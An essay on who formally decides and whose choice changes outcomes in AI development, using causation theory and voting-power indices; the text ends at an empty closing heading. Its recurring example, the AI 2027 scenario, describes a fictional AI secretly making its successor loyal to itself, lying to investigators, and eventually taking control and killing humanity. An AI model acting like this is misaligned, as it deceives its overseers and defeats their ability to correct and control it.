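# Proximate and counterfactual pivotality: who decides, and whose choice changes the outcome, in the course of AI

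## Making a decision and changing the outcome are different things

Proximate pivotality and counterfactual pivotality are two senses in which an outcome can depend on a person. Someone is proximately pivotal, or the formal decider, when their vote, signature or order officially makes the decision. Someone is counterfactually pivotal when a different choice by them, in the same situation, would have changed the outcome. Often one person is both, and "it was up to her" can mean either, but a person can also be one without the other. In the development of advanced artificial intelligence, a few executives and officials hold most of the formal power, while several companies and at least two large states pursue much the same goal, so there is reason to expect that the formal decider is fairly often not someone whose choice would change the outcome.

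*AI 2027* (2025), a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, and by September 2027 the newest, Agent-4, does that research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to train into it, and it is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. The humans have only circumstantial evidence of this. After a leak and a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers argue that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is two months behind.

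The story then splits into two endings. In the first, "The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4." The company applies quick fixes, which fail. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, officials hand over more and more control, and in mid-2030 a later AI system, descended from both the American and the Chinese ones, exterminates humanity, mostly with biological weapons. In the second ending the committee, under public pressure and worried itself, "votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess." Investigators catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down and rebuilds from older, more transparent models. It eventually builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at everything) that obeys the committee. Poverty ends and people settle the solar system. This ending is far better, though a tiny group of people controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not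 endorse many of the choices in it, but they do think slowing down is a better choice than racing.

Who formally decided? And whose different choice would have changed what followed?

In the story, ten voters on a committee make the decision, although the scenario's summary is less clear. The AI Futures Project, which published both, writes at one point in the summary that OpenBrain decides and at another that the decision belongs to OpenBrain and senior defence officials. The text doesn't establish whose choice changes the outcome. None of the ten voters has a name or a recorded vote, and at least two of them would have to switch to change the result. The decisive choice might also belong to someone outside the committee: the researchers who raised the alarm, the person who leaked their memo, the President or the leadership of DeepCent.

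### Authority over a decision and leverage over an outcome

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision. In its model, a boss with formal authority and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. Some projects are so bad that neither person would choose without knowing what the projects are worth. The boss learns their values with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows the values, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his proposal. If neither knows, they choose no project. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

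Suppose the boss is busy and *E* is 0.3, while *e* is 0.8. The boss chooses 30% of the time, nothing happens 14% of the time, and the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead in the remaining 56% of cases, although he has no right to decide anything. The boss still does better by accepting his proposals than by refusing every one she has not checked herself. If she accepts them, her expected gain, before the cost of finding things out, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *B* is the value she places on her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from his favourite. With *α* at one half, she expects 0.58*B*, compared with 0.3*B* if she refuses. Overload and urgency strengthen the subordinate's position because they leave the boss less time to find things out for herself.

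The race ending of *AI 2027* is an extreme case of this. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations. This goes wrong because the officials mistakenly think that what Agent-5 wants is mostly good for them. In the model's terms, they have misjudged *α*.

Real authority is still control over a decision, however, and leverage concerns the outcome. Leverage is how likely a different choice is to change the outcome, and by how much. The subordinate in the model could settle which project goes ahead and yet have no leverage over whether the world gets the product, because a competitor will launch the same thing next month. Conversely, someone who controls no decision at all may supply the one fact that changes it. Formal role and leverage can combine in four ways, and a fictional example of each may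 help:

- Formal decider with leverage: the head of the only company able to train a certain model cancels it, and nobody else tries for ten years.
- Formal decider without leverage: a minister signs a licence that the law obliges her to grant, and a court would have granted it within the week had she refused.
- No formal role, with leverage: a night-shift technician reports an odd test result that nobody else would have looked at, and the board calls off a launch because of it.
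- No formal role, without leverage: a columnist urges the board to call off the launch, and the board, which has already made up its mind, never reads the column.

The minister and the technician are the difficult cases. Anyone who used signatures to identify the people who mattered would find the minister but miss the technician.

### Trajectories, scenarios and branch points

An AI trajectory is the path that AI development takes over time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, uses the word only for the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, and bases five scenarios on these three trajectories. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, similarly presents four scenarios of how AI might advance or slow down. Questions about leverage call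 for a wider sense that includes who controls the systems and what the systems do. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, differ much more in whose purposes AI serves than in how capable it becomes.

A scenario is a worked-out story about one such path. People write scenarios for different reasons. The Government Office for Science treats its scenarios as tools for testing policy, says they are not predictions, and declines to estimate how likely each one is. The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal. In *AI 2040*, the same group's next scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think should happen and present it as a plan.

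A branch point is first of all a place in a text, the moment at which a scenario splits into different endings. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project uses the term for the committee's decision, under the label "Branch point: slowdown or race?" The project finished the race ending first, then returned to that moment to write a more hopeful one. It could presumably have returned to a different moment.

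Political scientists have a separate term for a moment when people's choices really do matter more. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which agents' choices have a substantially heightened probability of affecting the outcome of interest. The probability must be higher during the period than before or after it. A period can qualify even if nothing changes. If a committee could well have stopped a project and seriously considered doing so, it has been through a critical juncture whether or not it stopped. So if the story's October 2027 is a critical juncture, it is one in both endings.

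### How the outcome description changes the answer

Who counts as pivotal also depends on how we describe the definition's "outcome of interest". Suppose a company is on course to build superintelligence in 2027, with two rivals a few months behind, and its chief executive cancels the project. She is pivotal if the outcome is "this company builds superintelligence in 2027", but probably not if it is "someone builds superintelligence", because one of the rivals builds it in 2028. The pivotal people for the second outcome, if there are any, may be two heads of state who could agree on a lasting ban and enforce it. Those two may have no influence over which company would come first without a ban.

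The endings of *AI 2027* show the same thing within one story.

| Outcome description | After the vote to continue | After the vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Yes | No; it arrives in April 2028 |
| China's leading AI is misaligned | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity survives 2030 | No | Yes |

If we compare only these two endings, no committee member's vote could be pivotal for the first or third description, because the endings agree on them. For the second, the vote shifts the date by some months. The vote makes the difference between extinction and survival only for the fourth, and even then many later decisions come between the vote and the result.

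Historians face this problem too. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a moment can be critical for one institution but not another. For example, a period that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged. Bakaiev, writing about whether history is necessary or contingent, connects how specifically an event is described with whether it is overdetermined, meaning that it has two or more causes that are each enough to produce it. This connection makes intuitive sense. "Someone builds superintelligence" can come true in far more ways than "this company builds it in 2027", so blocking one route does less to prevent the broader outcome.

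Contingency is also a matter of degree. The paper *Historical contingency* defines an event as more contingent the more easily a small change in initial conditions would have led to a different outcome. Under that definition, the same events can be highly contingent when described in detail and close to necessary when described in general terms.

To some extent, people can get any answer they like by choosing how to describe the outcome. If the outcome is "the training run finishes at 3.14 on a Tuesday afternoon", someone who delayed the run by spilling coffee on a keyboard is pivotal. The remedy is to choose a description based on what one cares about before looking for the pivotal person. Someone who cares about human survival and someone who cares about which firm makes the money can study the same vote and correctly name different people. Dates need particular care. In *AI 2040*, action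 by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In that scenario, the governments are pivotal for whether someone builds it by 2030, but not for whether someone builds it at all. It would be odd to conclude that they achieved nothing, since the plan is meant to provide ten years of preparation.

### Why the distinction matters

The distinction determines what forecasters need to predict. The committee members' views may matter more than any trend in computing power if their vote changes the outcome, but hardly matter if it doesn't. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the same forecasters (Lifland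 and Kokotajlo, 2026), had put measured progress at about 65% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on the proviso about a slowdown, which raises the questions of who would order one and whether it would slow the whole field or only the company that obeyed.

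The formal deciders are the obvious targets for people with limited time and money to influence AI. The AI Futures Project warns of "pivotal decisions made by a small group" of company leaders and officials, where "pivotal" could mean either proximate or counterfactual pivotality. But its members' more recent proposals mostly require action by more than one company. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and *AI 2040* relies on two governments. A single company's Oversight Committee could not bring about either plan. If those proposals are aimed at the right people, six sympathetic votes at OpenBrain would help, but most of the work would remain.

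How much blame people deserve depends only loosely on how much their choices change the outcome. A committee member who votes for a reckless project, knowing that it will pass without him, changes nothing but may well deserve blame for the vote. A technician who oversleeps and misses an unusual test result may deserve very little blame, even if the mistake changes a great deal. "It would have happened anyway" can therefore be true and still be a poor excuse. It can also be false, and the people who say it are rarely in a good position to know.

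A person's leverage over an outcome rests on four conditions:

1. The person's choice changes the formal decision, either directly through a vote or an order or indirectly through its effect on those who decide.
2. Another person in the same post would have chosen differently.
3. The decision holds, in the sense that people carry it out and nobody soon reverses it or works around it.
4. Nobody else would bring about the same outcome anyway.

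## How something can be a cause without making a difference

The last of these conditions can fail even for someone who clearly caused the outcome. For example, a company might train a dangerous system that a rival would otherwise have trained two months later. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over such cases for decades because the simplest account of causation gets them wrong. Most of their revised accounts count the company as a cause by setting the rival aside, which someone asking about leverage can't do.

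### The but-for test

The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American tort and criminal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* attributes the test's appeal to the fact that people care a great deal whether an act made a difference to what happened.

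David Lewis gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his analysis, in which one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis decides what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. For example, "If the chief executive had cancelled the project, nobody would have built the system" is true if some world where she cancels and nobody builds the system is more like the actual world than any world where she cancels and somebody still builds it.

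The comparison normally holds the past fixed until about the moment of the event and lets everything afterwards follow from the change. If we ask what would have happened had the chief executive cancelled, we should leave her rivals' plans as they were on the day she chose, and then let them react to her choice. We shouldn't reason backwards that only a timid chief executive would have cancelled, and that a timid one would have lost her best engineers years ago. The words "in the same situation" in the definition of counterfactual pivotality mean that the past is held fixed in this way.

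Even in simple cases, the test requires knowledge that people rarely have. Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. To apply the test, we would need to know whether anyone would have thought to throw the preserver, and whether they would have thrown it in time and far enough. The phrase "if he had not destroyed it" also leaves open what he would have done instead. "If she had not approved the training run" is just as vague. She might have postponed it for a week, cancelled it or resigned in protest, and her rivals might have reacted differently to each.

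### Two fires and two rocks

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires merged and burned down the plaintiff's house. The outcome was overdetermined, meaning that either fire alone would have been enough. Without one fire, the other would still have burned the house, so by the but-for test neither fire was a cause. Wright (2001) calls that conclusion absurd in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, and courts refuse to draw it.

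Pre-emption defeats the but-for test in a different way. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock, also on target, flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy obviously breaks the bottle, and Billy doesn't. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so her throw fails the test too.

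Two companies can be in the position of the two fires or in that of Suzy. Suppose Aster and Beacon each have the chips, data and staff to train the same system, and the outcome is "the system becomes public this year". In the June story, both companies publish it at noon on 1 June, like the two fires. In the March story, Aster publishes on 1 March while Beacon is on course to publish its own copy on 1 May, so Aster is in Suzy's position. In both stories, Aster's staff trained the system and put it online, but Aster's decision to train it is not a but-for cause of the outcome.

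Lewis tried to deal with pre-emption by looking for chains of dependence. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin taking aim, because the second would have fired if she hadn't. But once her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. For Lewis, such a chain was enough to make her a cause. By the same reasoning, Aster would be a cause if Beacon had scrapped its training run in February on hearing that Aster was ahead.

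The chain breaks if Beacon carries on, because the outcome then doesn't depend on any intermediate step. Beacon's copy is still on its way when Aster publishes, just as Billy's rock is still in the air when the bottle breaks.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different approach in 1959, and Wright developed it into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Several such sets can exist at once.

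The first fire, together with oxygen, fuel along its path and the lack of a downpour, was enough to burn the house, and those other conditions would not have been enough without the fire. The same is true of the second fire and its own set of conditions, so both fires were causes. If the second fire had arrived after the house had burned down, its set would have lacked a necessary condition, a house still standing, and only the first fire would have been a cause.

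Wright's version also covers contributions too small to be enough alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each put a little sewage into a creek, and the stench made the plaintiff's land downstream useless. No single mill's sewage would have done any harm alone, and the harm would presumably have happened without any one mill. If, say, the sewage from 15 mills was enough to cause the harm, then any mill and 14 others form a set that is enough, but would not be without that mill. Every mill therefore contributed to the harm.

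In the June story, Aster's decision to train, together with its chips, its staff and the absence of a law against publication, formed a set of conditions that was enough to make the system public. Without the decision, the other conditions were not enough. Aster is therefore a cause, and so is Beacon. In the March story, Beacon's set would have to include the system still being unpublished when Beacon came to publish it. That condition was never met, so only Aster is a cause.

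Wright concedes that jurors could not apply the full test and suggests a plainer question for hard cases: was the act part, however small, of the sequence of events that actually produced the outcome? This works well for finding out who did what. But Aster's sufficient set contains nothing about Beacon, so the test can't show whether Aster could have prevented anything. Someone deciding whether to spend a year lobbying Aster would also need to know about Beacon.

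### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the counterfactual question but ask it under altered circumstances. In their approach, which Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains, we describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how some variables determine others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

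1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set some other variables so that the outcome depends on the event. With the event in place, the outcome must also survive if we return any variables on the path between them to their actual values.
3. The event has no superfluous parts. Dropping a match can cause a forest fire, but "dropping a match and sneezing" can't.

The June story illustrates the second condition. Let *A* be 1 if Aster trains the system and 0 if it doesn't, let *B* be the same for Beacon, and let *P* be 1 if the system becomes public. Then *P* = max(*A*, *B*), which makes *P* equal to 1 if at least one company trains. While *B* is 1, changing *A* to 0 leaves *P* at 1. But if we set *B* to 0, *P* depends on *A*, so Aster is a cause. Beacon is also a cause, by the same argument.

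This model can't separate the June story from the March one, because it has no variable for who got there first. We need two more. Let *X* be 1 if Aster is the first to publish, and let *Y* be 1 if Beacon is. The equations for the March story are:

- *X* = *A*
- *Y* = *B*(1 − *X*)
- *P* = max(*X*, *Y*)

Both companies train, so *X* is 1, *Y* is 0 and *P* is 1. To test whether Aster is a cause, we set *B* to 0. *P* then depends on *A*, and nothing on the path interferes, so Aster is a cause. To test Beacon, we set *A* to 0, and *P* then depends on *B*. However, Beacon's path to *P* runs through *Y*, which was actually 0. If we return *Y* to 0 while *A* is 0 and *B* is 1, *P* becomes 0, so Beacon fails the second condition and is not a cause.

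Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that Halpern later revised the definition to focus on variables frozen at their actual values. This makes the March story simpler. If we freeze the fact that Beacon was not first, the outcome depends on Aster, but no actual fact we could freeze makes it depend on Beacon. The revision changes the answer for June. The cause is now Aster's and Beacon's decisions together, because if we freeze either decision as it actually was, the outcome doesn't depend on the other.

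Halpern accepts that the verdict depends on the model and regards this as an advantage, since people can then argue about which model describes the world better. Some verdicts are still hard to accept. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the person survives. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that lightning or a match could have started alone, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though there was no poison. Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and disregard those that are not at least as normal as what actually happened. As he admits, a modeller can then remove any unwelcome cause by choosing a suitable ranking.

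Counterfactual accounts can handle overdetermination and pre-emption by holding some facts fixed, but Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that this strategy gives the wrong results for switches. A switch selects one of two routes to the same result. Suppose an official has to award the last available chips to Aster or Beacon, and either would use them to train and publish the same system. She chooses Aster. If we hold fixed the fact that Beacon didn't train the system, the system's publication depends on her award, so she seems to have caused it. But she only settled who would publish it. The but-for test does better here, because the system would have been published whichever she chose.

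The Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold Beacon fixed, out of the way, to see what Aster contributed. This doesn't measure Aster's leverage, because Beacon would not really have stayed out of the way. A chief executive at Aster deciding whether to cancel can't assume that it would.

### When and how, as well as whether

By 2000 Lewis had changed his mind about chains of simple dependence. One reason was a case in which a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. But they heard the sergeant too, and perhaps nothing interrupted the process that his order began. If so, theories that identify the backup by its interrupted process can't explain why the sergeant is not a cause.

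In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) therefore looks at when and how an event happens as well as whether it does. He begins with an obvious reply to the case of Suzy and Billy, that Billy's rock would have produced a different shattering. This kind of reply is sometimes right. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually, but his hanging still caused his death. However, we don't normally think a slight delay turns one event into another.

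Lewis avoids the question by introducing alterations, which are slightly different versions of an event, or very similar events, that vary in time or manner. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first, not too distant from what actually happened, would have led to different alterations of the second. A cause is an event connected to the effect by one or more steps of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown it a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently or sooner, while similar changes to Billy's throw would have made practically no difference.

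In the March story, Aster could have delayed the system's release to the public by publishing a week later, or made the system safer by training it to refuse more requests. Small changes to Beacon's plans would not have affected what came out on 1 March. This test is closer to leverage than the previous ones, because the date and the design may be all that Aster's choices can change.

The theory seems to count too many things as causes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but most people would say it caused only the delay. Likewise, if poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner influences his death. Billy's throw also has some influence, since the bottle would have broken differently if he had thrown before Suzy. Lewis has to treat that alteration as too distant from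 what actually happened, and it is unclear how to measure the distance. He says we can neglect very small influences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. The difference between Suzy's influence and Billy's is still one of degree, even if we talk as though it were all or nothing.

Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, continues the dispute with cases named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose best-known examples involve a standby who would step in if someone were about to act differently. Such a standby could be a problem for Lewis's theory. If someone stood ready to correct every departure from Aster's plan, so that exactly the same system came out on the same day, Aster would still have trained the system, but changing Aster's decision would not have changed the outcome.

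When we ask about leverage, we can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what difference something made. "The rain delayed the fire by a month" is true whether or not the rain counts as a cause of the fire.

| Test | Question | June: both publish at once | March: Aster publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Would the outcome have happened without this? | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
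| NESS | Was this a necessary part of a set that was enough? | Both are causes | Aster is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl (original) | Does the outcome depend on this in suitably altered circumstances? | Both are causes | Aster is a cause |
| Influence | Do small changes in this change whether, when or how? | Both are causes if each affects what comes out | Aster is a cause |

### Dependence that survives a change in circumstances

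Even when an outcome depends on someone, the dependence may be fragile. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones, and insensitive to the extent that it would still hold. If Suzy alone throws a rock and breaks a bottle, her rock would still have broken it on a warmer day, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right. But suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The shattering depends on the scratch, but the scratch wouldn't have led to it if Billy had been absent or had made no promise. Woodward thinks this sensitivity is partly why it sounds so strange to say that the scratch broke the bottle.

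A claim of dependence involves two conditionals: if the cause happens, the effect happens, and if the cause doesn't happen, the effect doesn't either. Woodward argues that our causal judgements are affected mainly by how sensitive the first conditional is to changes in circumstances. For leverage, the sensitivity of the second matters at least as much. Suppose Beacon has run short of chips this year. "If Aster trains the system, it becomes public" would be true whatever happened to Beacon. "If Aster doesn't train it, it doesn't become public" is true only while the shortage lasts. Aster looks like a clear cause and is pivotal for now, but it would stop being pivotal if Beacon received a delivery of chips.

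Sensitivity to circumstances is a bigger problem for planning than for hindsight. Suppose a night-shift technician reported an odd test result that led a board to call off a launch. She was pivotal because the cancellation depended on her report, even if it also depended on who was working that night and whether the board was willing to listen. But those conditions were too uncertain for anyone to have sensibly relied on her report in advance.

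### Proximate cause in law

Lawyers use "proximate cause" to mean something different from the proximate, or formal, decider. When a defendant's act preceded some harm, English and American courts generally ask whether the act was a cause in fact, usually starting with the but-for test, and whether it was a proximate cause, which determines whether the defendant is liable for that particular harm. Wright complains that the term wrongly suggests the cause nearest in space or time. In one study, almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood it, and some of them thought it meant an "approximate cause".

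Some limits on liability have been openly based on policy. When a railway's sparks burned an entire town, the "first house rule" made the railway liable only for the house or houses the sparks ignited directly, even though the destruction of the other houses depended just as much on the sparks. The stated reason was that full liability might ruin a developing industry.

Other limits concern the defendant's fault. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, his death does not result from the risk that made dropping it negligent. Under the "harm-within-the-risk" test, the person who dropped it is not liable for negligent homicide, even though the man would have lived if the can had not fallen.

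Someone else's later act can also end liability. In Halpern's example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob then throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious, even though the fire depends on her spill in both cases. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) explains proximate cause in general along these lines: nearer causes can take on all the responsibility, leaving none for more remote ones.

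Legal theorists disagree about whether proximate cause is a question of policy or partly one of causal fact. Either way, it does not measure how much a choice changes the outcome. Suppose Aster publishes its system and a criminal deliberately uses it to attack a hospital. A court might hold only the criminal liable, even if the attack would have been impossible had Aster not published the system.

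### Does someone matter only if they make a difference?

The two fires give us good reason to think that people can matter to an outcome that would have been the same without them. If a fire matters only when it makes a difference, then the house burned down and no fire mattered to its burning. In the June story, Aster and Beacon could each truthfully say that the other would have published the system anyway. Yet someone published the system. Whether such an act can be wrong is a further question, but it seems perverse to say that neither company had anything to do with the system becoming public.

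The but-for test also counts too many things as mattering. For example, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland, and on Martian spaceships not coming to help the Spanish.

The philosopher Robert Northcott denies that pre-emption undermines the view that causation is counterfactual dependence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other defenders of this view describe the outcome more precisely and ask whether the house would have burned at the same time and in the same way. That helps with the fires, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on legal causation, a sufficiently detailed description seems to make everything a cause of everything else.

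A more convincing defence of the but-for test concedes that it doesn't capture all of causation. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes dependence from production, the relation we mean when we say that one event helped bring about another. Aster's decision produced the publication on 1 March, but whether the system became public that year didn't depend on it. The fires show only that the but-for test is a bad test of production. We can still use it to test what a choice could have changed, which is what someone needs to know when deciding what to do or whom to persuade. This defends the test as a measure of leverage, but leaves open who built the system and who deserves blame for it.

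So the fact that Aster's decision brought about the system's publication doesn't show that Aster could have kept the system from the public. We also can't infer that someone produced an outcome because it depended on her. If a gardener forgets to water the flowers and they die, their death depends equally on the gardener's inaction and the Queen's, since they would have lived if either had watered them. Similarly, a head of state who never thought about AI might have been able to stop both Aster and Beacon with a ban. If so, the system's publication depended on her inaction, though few people would say that she caused it. Anyone who says that a person "determined" whether the world got such a system should therefore say whether they mean that the person helped to produce the outcome or that a different choice would have changed it.

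## How much one vote counts in a committee

A committee's voting rule fixes exactly how its members' choices combine into a decision, so several measures can put a number on each member's part in the result. The Penrose–Banzhaf index gives the chance, before anyone votes, that one member's vote will decide the matter. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, from *Responsibility and Blame*, measures, once the votes are in, how close a member came to being decisive. The Shapley value divides all the credit for a result among the members. These measures cover only the formal decision, not whether it holds or whether someone else would have brought about the same outcome anyway.

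### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose three people hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes in a council that decides by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so all three have the same power, as Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power*, even though the first has about three times as many votes as the third. A person's power depends on how often their vote changes the result.

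The Penrose–Banzhaf index counts these occasions. We list every group of other members who might vote yes, and check for each group whether one more yes, from member *i*, would turn defeat into victory. The index is the fraction of groups for which it would:

*PB*ᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of members, *S* runs through all the groups that leave out *i*, and *v* is 1 for a group with enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 for any other. Each member of the three-person council can join four such groups and is decisive in two of them, so each has an index of 1/2.

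Some voters have an index of zero. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) cites a 1976 finding that Luxembourg had no power in the Council of Ministers of the European Union's predecessor. Under the original rules, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Its minister was a formal decider on proposals that needed a qualified majority, but could never change the result.

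In a committee of ten where a motion needs six votes to pass, a member is pivotal if exactly five of the other nine vote yes. If each of the nine votes by coin toss, there are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely combinations of votes, of which 126 have exactly five yeses. The member's chance of being pivotal is therefore 126/512, or about 25%.

She will be on the winning side much more often than that. Under the same coin-toss assumption, Napel gives a member's chance of getting the result she votes for as one half plus half her index. For our committee that is about 62%. Even a member with Luxembourg's index of zero gets the result they vote for half the time, by luck.

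The gap widens when the committee mostly agrees. If each member independently favours the motion with probability 0.9, a member's chance of being pivotal is 126 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴, which is about 0.7%. Yet she gets the result she votes for about 90% of the time, so she may be on the winning side of almost every vote for years without her vote ever changing an outcome.

When everyone must consent, agreement among the other members makes one vote more likely to be decisive, rather than less. Later in the slowdown ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee adopts a new procedure for changing the Spec, the document that sets out how the company's AIs should behave. Any change now requires "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee", which has grown to between ten and twenty people. If this means unanimity, a member is pivotal only when everyone else says yes. With ten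 members, the chance of that is 1 in 512 if the others vote by coin toss, but about 39% if each of them is independently 90% likely to agree.

### When members lean the same way

The Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes that each member is as likely to vote yes as no and votes independently of the others. Real committee members, like the fictional ones in *AI 2027*, read the same briefings and answer to the same public, so their votes are not independent.

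Suppose the news is alarming half the time and reassuring the other half. Each member has a 90% chance of voting to slow down when it is alarming and a 10% chance when it is reassuring. Overall, each member still votes to slow down half the time, but a close vote is now very unlikely whatever the news, and a member's chance of being pivotal falls from 25% to about 0.4%. So even if we know that every member is undecided, we can't tell whether any one of them matters without also knowing whether the same things will sway them all.

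A less extreme way to model shared pressure leads to another well-known measure, the Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató describe two models by Philip Straffin. In one, every voter has a separate, random probability of supporting the proposal, which comes to the same thing as tossing coins and gives the Penrose–Banzhaf index. In the other, a single random probability applies to everyone, because some proposals appeal to nearly all voters, some to hardly any, and others divide them. A voter's chance of being pivotal is then the Shapley–Shubik index:

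φᵢ = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *s* is the size of group *S*. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only describes a queue. If the members join the yes side one at a time in random order, the index is the chance that member *i* is the one whose arrival provides enough votes. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) draws the contrast in these terms: the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of voters as equally likely, while the Penrose–Banzhaf index does so with every combination. When ten members need six votes, the sixth person in the queue is pivotal, and each member has a 1 in 10 chance of being sixth.

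So the figure for one member of the same committee may be 25%, 10%, 0.7% or 0.4%, depending on how we think its members decide. Petróczy and Csató prefer the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU's governments because they consider those governments' preferences similar rather than independent.

The choice of model matters far more in large electorates. With a million voters, the coin-toss model gives each a chance of about 1 in 1,250 of deciding the election, while the shared-probability model gives 1 in a million. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. The assumption implies that the chance of a decisive vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, but in their data it was roughly inversely proportional to the number itself. That result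 may not hold for a group of ten, but it is a reason to distrust the 25% figure.

Correlated votes can also make someone more powerful. If five members always vote yes and four always vote no, the tenth decides every vote. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman shows that committee members can raise their own voting power by agreeing to vote together, and that this can lower the committee's average. Suppose three of our ten members agree to cast all their votes for whichever side at least two of them prefer, while everyone's preferences remain coin tosses. Each of the three is now pivotal about 36% of the time, and each of the other seven only about 16%. The average across all ten drops from 25% to 22%.

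Kokotajlo and colleagues put company leaders and several government employees on the ten-member Oversight Committee, but don't say how many of each. If six members came from the company and voted as a bloc, the four officials' votes could never change the outcome, just as Luxembourg's couldn't under the EEC's original qualified-majority rules. The government's "much-needed oversight" would then be limited to trying to persuade the company's members.

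Arguing can also affect the result. Napel warns that power indices describe a voting rule and may not help much in predicting a particular vote, where friendships and rhetorical skill can matter more. The indices also take the proposal as given. In *AI 2027* the chief executive "feigns neutrality" and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. If that offer changed three votes, it had more effect than any single vote could.

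### After a 6–4 vote

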